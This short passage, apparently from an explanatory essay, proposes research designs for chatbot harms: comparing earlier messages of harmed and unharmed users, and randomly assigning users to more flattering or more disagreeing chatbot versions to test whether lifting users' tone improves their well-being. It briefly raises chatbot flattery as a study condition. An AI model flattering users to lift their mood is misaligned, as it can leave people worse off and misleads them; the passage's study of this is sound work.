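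Rare harms need a different approach. Researchers could find people who have been harmed, as Moore and colleagues did, and compare their earlier messages with those of similar users who were not harmed. This would show whether tone changed before the harm and whether it changed as often in the unharmed users. Companies could help by sharing anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases, which Moore and colleagues recommend.

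A company would also want to know whether making users' tone more positive makes them better off, which prediction alone can't establish. It could randomly assign the people in the year-long study to different versions of the chatbot, some more flattering and others more willing to disagree, then compare their tone and well-being. If the versions that raised tone most didn't improve people's friendships or sleep or reduce their loneliness after a year, the company would have no good reason to treat a rise in tone as a success.
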